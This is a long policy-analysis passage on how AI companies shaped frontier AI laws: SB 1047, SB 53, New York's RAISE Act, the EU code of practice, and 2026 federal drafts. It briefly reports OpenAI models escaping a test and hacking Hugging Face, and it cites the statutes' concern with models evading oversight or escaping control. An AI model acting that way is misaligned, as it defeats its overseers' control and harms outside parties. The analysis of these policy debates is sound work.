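Supporters of federal preemption, who complain of a patchwork of state laws, have a better case for trucks than for robotaxis. A robotaxi usually works around one city, under one state's rules, while a long-haul truck may cross several states in a day. If just one of those states requires a person on board, the company must station drivers at the border or reroute the truck around that state, and either choice reduces the savings from having no driver. Differences in reporting or registration rules add office work but do not stop the truck.

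The robotaxi business has grown under different state rules. Waymo says in its Illinois advertisement that it serves fifteen cities, from Los Angeles to Denver. Varied rules surely cost the business something, but the industry association gives no figure in its letter for cars or trucks.

Barring state rules before a federal standard exists also weakens oversight. If the 2017 draft had become law as written, California probably could not have kept a permit that depended on whether the driving system was safe. States would have kept control of insurance and registration but could not have used either to regulate the technology. Without its permit system, California could not have suspended Cruise as it did in 2023. It would have had to wait for action by federal officials, who would have had no power to approve the cars beforehand.

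The 2026 truck clause poses less of this risk, because each state rule stays in force until the agency rules against it. But the committee's summary mentions no waiting period. The agency could compare a state's rule on driverless trucks with older trucking regulations and set it aside during the two years before the new safety standard was due. Adding a sentence that delays preemption until the standard takes effect would prevent that, but the companies would face different state rules for longer.

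Differences among state rules also let researchers learn which rules work. After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board found no comprehensive study of that question. Researchers could still do one by comparing states that require a human in the truck with states that don't, but only while both kinds exist.

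## AI companies and the first frontier AI laws, 2023–2025

Companies that train large, general-purpose AI models did not need a new law to release them, because no American law forbade it and no agency had to approve a model first. When California took up the subject in early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic already offered their models to the public. Someone harmed by a model could still try to sue its maker for negligence under ordinary law. These companies were shaping limits on a lawful product, whereas Google in Nevada and General Motors in Michigan had sought permission for one whose legality was in doubt.

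The AI companies' businesses did not depend on changing the law, so they were not regulatory entrepreneurs in Pollman and Barry's sense. Most had reason to oppose any bill. But a statute could help a company if it restrained less careful rivals or headed off a harsher law, and some companies said they wanted protection against dangers their own products might create. A company with any of these motives could send a legislator the same letter, so the changes it asked for are better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gave.

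### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. His office had started consulting people in the industry the previous autumn, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it. GM had played that role in Michigan, but the sponsors of SB 1047 were groups that wanted more regulation.

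The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. In the final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of such a model had to:

- write a "safety and security protocol" before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down;
- assess before release whether the model could cause "critical harm," and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
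- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

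Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks for testing new models and adding safeguards as the models became more dangerous, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish such frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement." Wiener told legislators that he wanted to make these procedures compulsory because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

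The version before the committee in June had stronger enforcement provisions. It created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. The attorney general could seek penalties without showing that anyone had been hurt. The maximum was 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

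### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core," under which companies would publish a protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It wanted the state to let each company decide what its protocol contained and to rely mainly on liability if a catastrophe occurred.

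The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Comparing the letter with the final text shows which requests succeeded:

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against failures to publish or follow a protocol, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Large penalties only for actual harm or imminent danger; court orders available more widely |
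| Count the quality of a protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Included |
| Drop the rule that companies charge uniform prices | Dropped |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10 percent of the original cost if that is more, on further training of an existing model | Exemption set at $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
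| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader protection kept, with simpler duties for contractors |
| Drop the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Kept |

Unlike the record in Nevada and Arizona, the record here documents a company's influence on a bill's text. Anthropic's requests are public and preceded the amendments, and Wiener acknowledged them. In *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Crouse (2024) quotes him as saying he had accepted "very reasonable amendments." In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill."

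Others besides Anthropic also prompted changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, attributed the removal of the uniform pricing requirement to both startups and larger companies. He said the new division was dropped because several parties worried about overhead. Calvin also listed changes that tightened the bill, such as penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent what they find.

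Workers also shaped the text. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for stronger protection for people who report dangers, because existing law mainly covered reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said she helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic then asked legislators to narrow the protections, but they mostly refused. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about them in their own long letters.

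### From penalties before harm to liability after it

The most important amendment changed when the state could punish a developer. Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and skips a safety test that its protocol requires, but nothing goes wrong. Under the June version, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of roughly $20 million. Under the August version, that penalty was available only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If the model then helped someone carry out a mass attack, the company could face the penalty and damages, and a court would consider how good the protocol was and whether the company had followed it.

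California's amended AI safety bill limited the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe but did not remove it, although Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited Anthropic with its removal. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurred, and Anthropic complained that this left room for overreach. On penalties, the amendment went further than Anthropic had asked. The company had proposed that the state keep enforcing the duties to publish a protocol and be honest about it even where no one was hurt, but the final bill attached its large penalties only to harm or imminent danger.

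Anthropic argued for waiting until harm occurred because so little was known. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might require the wrong precautions and lock companies into them, whereas liability would let developers use what they knew and give them a reason to do so. It accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

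Liability alone is probably not enough. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the prospect of paying them deters it less as the possible disaster grows, and no payment can undo mass casualties. Someone must also prove afterward that a defect in the protocol contributed to the harm, which is hard if the state has no experts who understood the protocol beforehand. Anthropic was probably right that officials lacked experience with frontier models, but abolishing the body that might have acquired that experience would prolong the state's dependence on companies for the facts, which is the condition for information capture.

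Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, objected on other grounds. He told CalMatters, in remarks The Markup published, that he did not think the company should be trusted to follow its own procedures properly with so much money and power at stake. He said he had witnessed a violation of OpenAI's safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. No catastrophe followed, so a system that punished only actual harm would have given the state little to act on.

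### The companies that opposed the bill

Anthropic told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but said it was not certain. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle weapons and national security because it has the experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It was willing to let states regulate subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The argument resembles the carmakers' case for federal preemption, although Congress had passed no frontier AI law that could replace a state law.

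Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI named the protocols and the board that would oversee the rules, it objected to California handling these matters at all and proposed no new wording. Such a letter can help defeat a bill without changing its text.

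Meta's objections were more specific because anyone could download its Llama models for free and alter them, and it feared liability for what other people then did. In its letter, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Calvin answered in Government Technology that a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences. The August amendments partly addressed Meta's concern by stating that a developer was responsible only if its own model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

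Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Investors objected on behalf of startups. The NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, warned that the bill could stifle innovation, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a large venture capital firm, said it would put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Few startups could have spent $100 million on computing power for one model, so the bill would have directly regulated hardly any of them. A better argument was that the bill could harm startups indirectly, because they build products on free models and might lose access to them if Meta stopped releasing its own. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese free models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

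Some critics exaggerated what the bill did or attacked provisions that legislators had already changed. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this because the perjury clause punished lying to the state, and he later removed the clause. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, which it said was "demanding unrealistic guarantees." But three weeks earlier, legislators had replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," an ordinary standard in negligence law. The chamber also objected to identity checks and shutdown requirements, which were still in the bill.

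### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave its final approval a day later. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than on how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He feared the bill would give the public "a false sense of security."

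Newsom's veto message matched only some of the companies' arguments. He shared their concern about innovation, but a law based on danger instead of size could reach many more developers, including the startups whose investors had lobbied against the bill. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He answered "I disagree" to those who said that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. The opponents got the veto they wanted, but the message is not evidence that their lobbying produced it.

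### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework. In a June 2025 report, they called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those ideas, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The new law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish the required documents or report a serious incident, makes false statements about its risks,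 or breaks its own framework.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a transparency report on each new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The report covers matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.

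In a statement on the experts' report, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to create a level playing field. For companies that already published a framework, compliance would mostly mean continuing to do so, but they lost the freedom to stop or to depart quietly from a published framework. Competitors without a framework had to write one.

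SB 53 also resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter more closely than SB 1047 did. It largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, but enforces honesty about the contents. It creates no special regulator and requires no identity checks on cloud customers. In most cases, it gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, the period Anthropic had requested and Wiener had refused a year before. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. His statement shows that Anthropic took part, and the matching clauses suggest that it influenced the wording. But the governor's experts had also recommended transparency, and Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said it too had worked with Wiener and Newsom on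 the law.

SB 53 departed most from Anthropic's letter by omitting a clause that would make a developer share liability for a catastrophe when its framework was poor. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes beyond transparency by requiring companies to keep the promises they publish, but it sets no minimum for what those promises must achieve. Anthropic nevertheless became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported.

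The enacted law also dropped the requirement for outside audits. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would have required them from 2030, to give the small profession of AI auditors time to grow. Without audits, the state must rely on a company's own documents, incident reports and any employees who come forward to judge whether the company followed its framework.

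Meta called SB 53 a positive step, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it, which shows that a trade association's position can differ from that of its industry's largest companies. Legislators also responded to part of Newsom's veto message. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. But the law selects by size even more than the bill Newsom had vetoed for doing so.

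### How New York's RAISE Act moved toward California's

Two New York Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Their original bill included yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections, but they dropped both before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It still went further than SB 53 by barring large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

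Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the bill. That October, MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and Hochul rewrote the act this way. Her office first proposed replacing most of it with California's text. The sponsors kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025.

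| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as agreed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million in computing power for one model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
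| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The governor made the late changes after industry groups had lobbied her against the bill. Her changes reduced the penalties, raised the threshold and removed the ban on release. Bores said the sponsors had defeated a last-minute attempt by the industry to wipe out the bill, which can be true even though the bill lost its strictest clause.

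By copying from California, New York also adopted that state's compromises. Whatever Anthropic and others had contributed to SB 53 therefore shaped New York's law too, whether or not they had asked New York for it. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

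### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union began earlier, in 2021, when the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated systems mainly by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. General-purpose systems fit this scheme poorly because their makers cannot know every use customers will find for them. During 2022, legislators considered treating some of these systems as high-risk regardless of use.

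In September 2022, about two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the EU's proposed AI Act. Time magazine published the paper the following June. In it, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company said it had commented at the request of policymakers.

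Legislators dropped the wording OpenAI opposed, and the act they adopted in 2024 does not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default. It gives the makers of these models separate duties, and adds more for models with "systemic risk," which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The white paper shows that OpenAI made a specific request before legislators made a matching change. It does not show how much OpenAI influenced them, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that most of the burden should fall on the businesses that put a model to a risky use.

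Companies also lost some arguments in Brussels. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models largely regulate themselves. Mistral, a Paris startup that France was eager to protect, had lobbied for lighter rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The final AI Act still imposed binding duties on these developers.

### Drafting the European code of practice

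The act left the details of those duties to a code of practice, a voluntary document that a company can follow to show that it complies. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who had supported SB 1047. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the process when it opened in September 2024.

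The experts issued drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and published the final code in July 2025, more than two months late. Everyone could comment in writing and attend the large working groups, but the companies that made the models also got separate workshops with the experts. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that the companies would have to carry out the code and knew what was technically feasible. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, replied that the workshops gave the regulated companies privileged access while other participants had only minutes to speak in crowded online meetings.

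Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of the most powerful models had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, a change that caused particular anger. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that lawmakers had never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. Under the final code, companies are to consider these rights when they look for additional risks, but they must fully assess only four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

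This narrower list suited developers, some of whom had complained that the drafts went beyond the act. It also resembled the dangers their own frameworks already covered, much as SB 53's duties did. This overlap between the text and the companies' wishes is weaker evidence of influence than Anthropic's letter, whose requests can be matched with clauses in a bill. The experts wrote the text, and they kept a requirement that developers disliked and California had dropped. Makers of the most powerful models must have outside evaluators test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

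Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that the rules could slow Europe's development of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Authors', musicians' and publishers' associations thought the copyright chapter did too little to protect their members' work from use in training. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. It still had to obey the act, but would have to show the Commission by other means that it did.

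## Bills drafted or backed by AI companies in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft of a federal AI law in Congress. Two years earlier, it had sent California legislators proposed changes to someone else's bill. The new draft would have created federal controls on the most powerful AI models and barred states from writing some of their own. Other federal proposals that year also combined federal rules with limits on state rules, and much of the argument was about how strong the federal rules had to be to justify overriding the states.

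### White House pressure on the states

California and New York had frontier AI laws by the end of 2025, and the Trump administration did not want a different law in every state. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but legislators now had to consider that passing one might lead to a lawsuit and lost grants.

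Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a shift in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, he writes, officials had dismissed AI's national security risks and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. In early June the president signed another order, setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

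### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover theft of unreleased models, serious incidents, and the risk of a model used only inside the company evading human oversight.

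According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to undergo a form of outside audit and bar them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

In return, the bill would bar states for three years from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

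Development and use are hard to separate. A state might require companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging teenagers to self-harm. That rule would govern use, but a company would probably comply by changing how it trains the model, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development. Safety groups told Roll Call that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors claimed.

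The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the draft would turn the states' minimum into a federal maximum. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, but still called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* viewed the preemption clause more favorably, stressing that states would largely keep their authority over consumer applications.

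Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thought the bill was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far. He also thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to narrow the preemption and pass the rest.

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the frontier AI part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft. The bill would still preempt the states' frontier AI laws but exempts child safety laws. In October it was the main AI safety bill before Congress, but it had not passed. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

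### Outside evaluators in Illinois and Massachusetts

While Congress debated, states added the outside checks that California and New York had left out. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires yearly audits from 2028. The Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, which in August still needed the approval of the House and the governor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) compares the two:

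| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Once a year | Every 120 days |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company follows its own safety guidelines | How dangerous the model is, by the evaluator's own guidelines |

The second row matters more than the first. In Illinois, a company whose guidelines do not mention a certain kind of cyberattack could pass its audit without testing for it. A Massachusetts evaluator could test for that attack anyway and would have to publish the findings, but the state could not halt development, however bad the findings were.

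The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other large firms over the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic appears to have favored it, which is consistent with the company's call in June for outside testing. Anthropic's models would have faced the same evaluations as its rivals' models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about liability in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe if the developer had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI would have had to publish documents much like those it already produced, and would have been protected from lawsuits over ordinary carelessness. In California in 2024, Anthropic had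 argued for relying on liability instead.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's positions on safety rules moved a long way over the year.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposed California's SB 1047 |
| June 2026 | Published a federal blueprint with outside evaluators who could not block a model's release |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed |
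| September 2026 | Asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews |

OpenAI made its August request after its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The accident made it difficult to argue that the risks were too speculative for a state to regulate. It also gave OpenAI a reason to be seen supporting stricter rules, so it is unclear from the timing whether the company had changed its mind or was protecting its reputation. Legislators could hold OpenAI to the request in either case.

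On September 10, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would depend on what a model can do, and would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gates" suggests that a model would have to pass a test before release, but how much they would bind OpenAI depends on who could block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) pointed out that the evaluator in the June blueprint had no such power. OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

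OpenAI also negotiated that month over Adam's Law, a California chatbot law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, sees the negotiation as a sign that OpenAI has changed its approach to state bills and thinks the law could become a national standard. If so, OpenAI had the same reason to help settle the law's terms as Google had in Nevada.

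OpenAI had asked since 2024 for national rules to replace state ones, and the FRONTIER Act would create them. OpenAI would lose little by supporting a stronger SB 53 if Congress soon preempted that law. But the federal bill would also subject OpenAI to outside reviews that SB 53 does not require, so the company was not simply escaping regulation.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The Institute for Security and Technology likened the framework's testing system to the Federal Aviation Administration's, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Next Web noted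 in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company was also preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

Politico published a leaked copy of the confidential draft bill on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Three days later, a LinkedIn post spread the full text more widely.

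*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the draft. The 37-page document was last edited on September 29, and every page carried the label "Privileged & Confidential / Attorney Work Product." It had no sponsor or bill number, its findings section was empty, and penalty amounts were in brackets or blank. Rijo treated its origin as unverified because the word "Anthropic" appeared nowhere in it, but the company has confirmed its origin.

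The draft would have made the Department of Commerce the regulator of frontier AI. Its main provisions were these:

- It applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and also used a revenue test of $500 million.
- The largest developers had to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days.
- Outside evaluators had to assess their models every 180 days.
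- States could not impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or outside evaluation.
- States kept their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

An evaluator would register with Commerce but certify its own qualifications. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

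The bill's heaviest duties fell on the largest companies, including Anthropic, so it did not shut out small rivals as GM's definition of a manufacturer had done in Michigan. Anthropic stood to gain a single set of national rules, a choice of evaluator, and protection against a sudden government order to withdraw a model.

### How the government could have stopped a model

The blocking procedure caused most of the anger. Pieced together from Rijo, Stanciuc and a critical essay, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it worked roughly like this:

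1. Commerce had to identify a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
2. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. Commerce had to petition one federal court in Washington and make a detailed case of its own, separate from anything the evaluator had found.
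4. The court decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and had to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives real help in making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. The danger is serious, but the developer could argue that it is not imminent. The Commerce Department would have to prove that it is, perhaps while the model is already on sale, to a judge who doesn't have to give any weight to the department's experts.

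California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and let the company contest the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would have had to win its case before it could order a company to stop.

Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 and was now general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He argued that it probably made a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Although the draft created a new power to block models, it barred any other federal agency or official from suspending one, and was written to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk.

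Calvin also objected that the court had to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because Commerce could not win without showing a risk of mass harm. It would matter most when the evidence was uncertain, as it usually is for a new model.

The rules for evaluators also drew criticism. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft set no standards or licensing requirements for them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The ban on fees tied to the result would not prevent this, because a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator the next time. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. He wrote that the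 draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, with good provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's draft also conflicted with its stance in Massachusetts. In August the company had broken with its rivals over a state plan for public evaluations every 120 days. The draft it was circulating by October called for evaluations every 180 days and would have barred Massachusetts from requiring its own. But it would also have created a national power to suspend models, which the Massachusetts plan lacked.

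### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement with rebuttals. Cimino said federal policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, so the company had drafted one and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. In Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, this would count as free staff work for legislators who were already interested.

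Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard." He added that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. But he conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

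He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency orders under workplace safety law, and agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He added that the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. Unless the draft made exceptions, this seems to conflict with Stanciuc's description, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model.

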